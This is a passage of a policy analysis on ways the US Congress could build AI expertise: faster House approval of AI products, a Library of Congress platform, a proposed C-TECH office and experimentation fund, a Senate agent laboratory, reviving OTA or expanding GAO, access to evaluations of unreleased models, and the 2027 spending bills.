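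| An experimentation fund for support agencies | An appropriation | The agencies' knowledge of commercial products |
| A laboratory where Senate staff try agents | Approval from the Sergeant at Arms | Staff's experience of agents |
| A revived Office of Technology Assessment | An appropriation, plus a change in the law if it is to run its own tests | Independent analysis |
| A larger technology team at GAO | An appropriation | Independent analysis, and perhaps tests of products on sale |
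| A right to see evaluation results | A new law, or the companies' consent | Knowledge of unreleased models |

### Faster approval and public lists

The House can take more than a year to approve a product, and some suppliers never get a formal answer. Wilson described these delays to House appropriators in March 2026 in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*. A product could be badly out of date by the time staff get it.

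The House puts every submission through the same review, whatever its risk. Wilson asked for $500,000 to hire more reviewers and to match the depth of each review to the risk. Small updates to approved products would get a quick review, and so would products with a good security record in similar government settings. Products that need sensitive data about members or constituents would still get a full review.

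The trouble with this plan is that a small update can turn a chatbot into something closer to an agent. A supplier could easily describe a change like ChatGPT's new Word assistant as minor. Even if the House already uses the updated product, reviewers would have to ask what it can do that the earlier version couldn't.

Wilson's $500,000 would go to the House, but the Senate Sergeant at Arms (SAA) could also sort its reviews by risk, probably without a new law. Quicker reviews would let staff use tools closer to those that companies currently sell, but wouldn't give them access to models that companies don't release.

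Wilson also wants the House to publish its technology requirements and explain how suppliers can submit a product. That would help suppliers more than members of the public who want to know which tools staff use. The American Governance Institute's *Policy Proposals to Consider for Inclusion in the FY 2027 Appropriations Bills* goes further and recommends a public, continuously updated inventory of technology projects across the legislative branch. The inventory would cover tools for legislative data and congressional operations, so it might leave out ordinary chatbots. The institute also wants the Senate to publish its spending reports as data, which would make AI purchases easier to find.

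The SAA could publish the products and their permitted uses while keeping the security settings private. A security officer might object that a public list would help attackers choose which products to study, but this is a weak objection to naming the Senate's three chatbots because the press has already named them.

The two chambers could also share some of this work. Senate appropriators encouraged the SAA in fiscal year 2025 to develop technology with the House, and a year later directed it to draw up an agreement for doing so. With an agreement, Senate aides might be able to use the sandbox the House is building for advanced AI.

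A shared House and Senate AI project could stall over whether each office must consent, as a much simpler joint project has. According to the American Governance Institute, the House is developing a staff directory for the whole legislative branch, but the Senate has mostly not supplied its data because some people there think each office must consent first.

### Should the Library of Congress build its own platform?

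The Library of Congress has asked for an extra $5.4 million to set up a central AI platform. It would use the platform to develop and manage models that analyse legislative data for the Congressional Research Service (CRS), and to help organise its own collections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). Robert Newlen, the acting librarian, told House appropriators that without a platform "we will be left behind, as will Congress".

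The best argument for the platform is confidentiality. CRS could hardly send the private memos it writes for members to an outside company without strong protections. On its own platform, it could train models on confidential congressional data.

Wilson objects that Newlen also said CRS could not tolerate a single invented fact or bad citation. No AI system can meet that standard, so she expects an expensive platform to sit unused. CRS has tested AI summaries for years and still has thousands of bills without a summary. She also opposes buying custom models through multi-year contracts, because commercial models improve too quickly for any contract to keep up.

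Her objection is strongest if CRS wants software that needs no human check. If an analyst reviews every summary, CRS only needs to know whether correcting an AI draft takes less time than writing the summary from scratch. It could measure this on the five commercial products it already plans to test, before Congress pays for a platform.

Other legislatures have built specialised systems. Noveck told the Committee on House Administration that Brazil's Ulysses platform helps staff analyse bills, find relevant experts and spot conflicting amendments. Chile has a system that checks proposals against the constitution. These systems help with legislative work but don't help test frontier models.

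### C-TECH and the experimentation fund

Wilson's largest request was $1 million for a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office, or C-TECH. It would be an independent, nonpartisan House office, starting with six staff who would train aides, hold office hours, write practical guides, and approach offices that hadn't asked for help. Wilson modelled it on the House's whistleblower office, which was also created to do a job that no existing office did.

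One reason for an independent office is that Microsoft delivers the training that the House began hosting in February. A supplier can explain its own product well, but it has little reason to teach staff when a rival's product works better or when not to use AI at all. The House also has an AI Center of Excellence, but it has had no dedicated staff or money.

With more than 10,000 House staff, six trainers would each have about 1,700 people to teach. In classes of 25, each trainer would need 68 sessions to teach them all once. That is feasible within a year, but it leaves little time for repeat sessions as the products change.

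The strongest objection to C-TECH is that the House's chief administrative officer already offers AI classes and could expand them without a new office. C-TECH would also focus on tools the House has approved, so it might not show anyone how an agent behaves. It would not serve the Senate, which would need its own version or an agreement to share the trainers.

Wilson also proposed a $650,000 fund to let eight support bodies try AI products for a year. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills would cost, would get $250,000, and CRS would get $100,000. Six others would get $50,000 each:

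- the Joint Committee on Taxation
- the House Office of the Legislative Counsel
- the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, which maintains the U.S. Code
- the Architect of the Capitol
- the House sergeant at arms
- the House clerk

Each would compare at least two products, which should make it less likely to commit to one supplier too early. The people who do the substantive work, rather than the technology staff, would lead the tests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would get nothing because it already has its Innovation Lab.

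The fund would help the Senate more directly than C-TECH would, because $400,000 would go to CBO, CRS and the Joint Committee on Taxation, which serve both chambers. A tax specialist who had compared two products on real tax questions could warn a Senate aide about the mistakes each one makes.

However, $50,000 might pay for some licences and part of one person's time. The results would also go out of date quickly, and the money would last only a year. The fund would show whether products are good at the agencies' own work, but not whether the models behind them are dangerous.

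### Borrowing experts for a hearing

Committees can get some technical help without hiring anyone. Noveck told the Committee on House Administration that the Federation of American Scientists once recruited more than 600 volunteer scientists, who contributed information and questions to more than 40 congressional hearings. The hearings' subjects included clean energy, COVID-19 testing and Facebook's planned digital currency.

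Brazil's Senate does something similar with the general public. In 2024 it received 69,000 questions for 440 hearings, about 157 per hearing, and senators responded to roughly 90% of the questions. Staff use AI to group similar questions and flag unusual ones. They also write to people who have previously taken part on related subjects, which increases participation three- to fourfold.

Noveck proposed a trial in which a House subcommittee would ask the public for questions to put to witnesses. Each person would also explain why the question matters and supply any evidence for it. She thought this could start within weeks at little or no cost.

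A Senate committee could use the same form before questioning an AI company. A security researcher might suggest a question that no aide would have thought of. Companies could also get people to submit friendly questions, so staff would still have to choose carefully. The volunteers would have no more access to unreleased models than the senators do.

### A laboratory for Senate staff

None of these requests would give Senate aides an agent to try. The SAA could let them try one in a small laboratory of separate computers that hold only public documents, which would avoid most of the security problems.

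It would not have to cost much. Assuming laptops cost $1,500 each and agent subscriptions cost $200 a month, 20 of each would cost the SAA $78,000 in the first year, plus the time of someone to run it. The $78,000 is less than 3% of the $2.8 million the SAA requested for AI licences.

Each participant could bring work they had already finished, such as a comparison of a published bill with existing law. They would predict how much of it an agent would get right, give the task to two agents, and grade the results much as Epoch AI's staff do.

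Comparing participants' predictions with the results would be useful in itself. If the agents did better than most participants predicted, that would be the first real evidence that Senate staff underrate them. If the agents did worse, there would be less reason to think that wider access would make staff take AI more seriously.

Staff time is probably the biggest obstacle. Aides who volunteer might also be the ones who already know the most about AI. The SAA could reduce this second problem by choosing participants by lottery and sending the results to all 100 senators' offices.

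### A new Office of Technology Assessment or a larger GAO team?

Several people have called for Congress to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which gave it technical advice until 1995. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) is one of the most recent calls, and Kevin Kosar and Zach Graves made a similar proposal in 2018. According to Transformer, Graves thinks an equivalent would now cost close to $100 million a year, more than twice OTA's last budget adjusted for inflation. He also thinks it would have to work differently, because committees are less central to Congress than they were in the 1990s.

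Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the law that created it, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. Because that law bars OTA from running laboratories, Congress would have to amend it before the office could test AI models itself. Without that change, OTA could hire a university or a private evaluator to run the tests.

Expanding GAO's technology team would be quicker than setting up a new OTA, since the team already exists and has experience with AI bills. It could also be cheaper. If each new specialist cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, 50 would cost $12.5 million, about an eighth of Graves's estimate for a new OTA.

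The main risk for an AI team at GAO is political. GAO has accused the Trump administration of violating budget laws, and the White House budget office argues that GAO has no authority over the administration (Heller 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). The team could therefore lose staff over a dispute unrelated to AI. A separate OTA would be safer from that dispute, but a small agency with few defenders is easy to close, as Congress showed when it closed the original OTA in 1995.

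GAO and OTA would both struggle to hire people who can test frontier models, because AI companies offer salaries and shares that Congress can't match. Kosar accepts that a new office would not attract people at the cutting edge of AI, although its staff would still know much more than the average legislator. According to Transformer, the British government exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits for this reason. Congress could do the same for a small team of testers, though other GAO or OTA staff might resent it.

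### What do other parliaments have?

Germany kept its equivalent of OTA. According to Transformer, Germany was one of the first countries to publish a parliamentary study on generative AI, six months after ChatGPT launched. The study is good evidence that an office like OTA doesn't have to be slow.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology is best known for short briefings. The European Parliament has a panel of its own members that commissions studies on new technology. Like OTA, these bodies mainly review research and consult experts. They can help a legislature understand how a model works, but they are not set up to test whether it can break into a power company's computers.

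In Britain, the AI Security Institute, which is part of the executive, does that kind of testing. Members of Parliament therefore have much the same problem as members of Congress, who have to rely on the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The lack of independent expertise may matter more in the United States, though. Kosar points out that civil servants do more to develop policy in parliamentary systems, whereas in the United States Congress has to write the laws. A British-style office for short briefings would be a cheap addition to the work of CRS and GAO, but it would not fill the gap in testing.

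### Access to unreleased models

Congress could require CAISI, or whichever regulator a frontier AI law sets up, to send its evaluation results to certain committees. For example, the law could require the regulator to send the full results, including failed tests and the number of attempts, to the chair and ranking member of the Senate Commerce Committee within 30 days of each evaluation. This would cost little, since the regulator would be running the tests anyway.

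The strongest objection is the risk of leaks. A detailed account of how a model broke into a piece of software could help an attacker do the same, and a company's rivals might learn how its model works. Committees could reduce the risk by keeping the most dangerous details in a secure room, as they do with intelligence, but a leak would still become more likely as more people were allowed to read them.

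Security clearances would solve only part of the problem. The American Governance Institute has proposed letting each House member have one aide with a TS/SCI clearance, which covers some of the government's most sensitive intelligence. If the government classified a report on an unreleased model, an aide would need a clearance to read it. But a company's own test results are usually confidential but not classified, so a clearance would give the aide no right to see them. The aide would also need enough technical knowledge to understand the results and notice serious flaws in the tests.

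Companies could also show unreleased models to staff directly. Congress could ask to join the next early-access programme like the one for Claude Mythos Preview, and it would not need to pass a law to do so. Staff would learn more from any demonstration if they chose some of the tasks.

A company can also withdraw its invitation. It might be less willing to invite a committee that had criticised it, and some staff might soften their questions to keep their access. A legal right to access would be better for oversight, though companies would probably oppose it more strongly.

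Congress already has some powers it could use. A Senate committee can subpoena a company's records, but its staff need to know which records exist, and the company can resist for months. GAO could review the government's tests of AI models, though this might be harder if an intelligence agency ran them. According to the American Governance Institute's *Legislative branch appropriations documents*, one witness asked House appropriators this year to restate GAO's legal authority to audit intelligence agencies. The request suggests that this authority is in some doubt in practice.

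### What is in the spending bills for 2027?

The House and Senate disagree about GAO's budget. In May, the House Appropriations Committee voted 34–28 for a bill that would give GAO $611.9 million, a cut of about a quarter, Roll Call reported. Senate Republicans proposed $860 million in November, an increase of nearly 6%, according to Heller. The difference is $248 million, about two and a half times what Graves thinks a new OTA would cost each year.

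The Senate's figure is roughly what GAO asked for, and it would still leave GAO with fewer staff than in 2024. GAO could add people to its technology team only by taking them from other work.

Some House members tried to reverse the cut. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) lists two amendments that failed, one to give GAO more money (27 votes to 33) and one to give it unspent money from the White House budget office (27 to 34).

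The Senate Appropriations Committee did not mark up any of its 12 spending bills this year because its members could not agree on the totals. Its chair, Susan Collins, published drafts to start negotiations with the House. The committee released the legislative branch draft on 12 November, with stopgap funding due to run out on 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

It is unclear whether C-TECH or the experimentation fund will get any money. None of the 18 amendments that the Congressional Research Service lists from the House committee's meeting was about either one. The Senate's draft doesn't show whether C-TECH will be funded, because it leaves out money for House offices, which negotiators usually add later. If Congress passes another stopgap instead, new projects will probably have to wait, since stopgaps mostly continue existing spending. In 11 of the past 30 fiscal years,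 Congress did not settle the legislative branch's budget until the following calendar year.

House members may be able to pay for some expertise themselves. The House bill would raise their combined office budgets by $50 million, to $900 million, according to a summary from the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Split equally among the House's 441 members and delegates, that would be about $113,000 each. An office could spend this on a technical adviser or AI subscriptions, but it could instead raise its existing staff's pay.

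### Does Congress want this capacity?

Kosar thinks the main obstacle is a lack of will. He told Transformer that Congress can set the size and funding of its support agencies as it likes, but doesn't seem to want to expand them. He thinks voters tend to assume Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians are willing to argue for more, even if they know what they are missing.

The budget figures mostly support him. A $100 million OTA would add about 1.4% to the legislative branch's $7.26 billion budget for fiscal year 2026, which is itself only about 0.4% of the money Congress allocates each year. Congress has also been willing to spend more on itself. The legislative branch's funding grew by about 26% after inflation between fiscal years 2016 and 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

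Much of that money has gone elsewhere. The Senate's draft would give the Capitol Police nearly $83 million more than last year, an increase large enough to cover most of the cost of a new OTA. The police have a strong case because threats against lawmakers are rising. But CRS, GAO and CBO have 45% fewer expert staff than in the mid-1970s, according to Noveck's testimony to the Committee on House Administration.

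Congress is divided on this. At least 27 members of the House committee voted for a larger GAO budget, and the Senate's Republicans rejected the House's cut. Heller reported that Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, complained that even the Senate's draft spends too little on supporting oversight of the executive branch.

Democrats will have more power over these decisions in the new Congress, but that may not be enough to bring back OTA. They controlled both chambers from 2007 to 2011 and did not reopen it.
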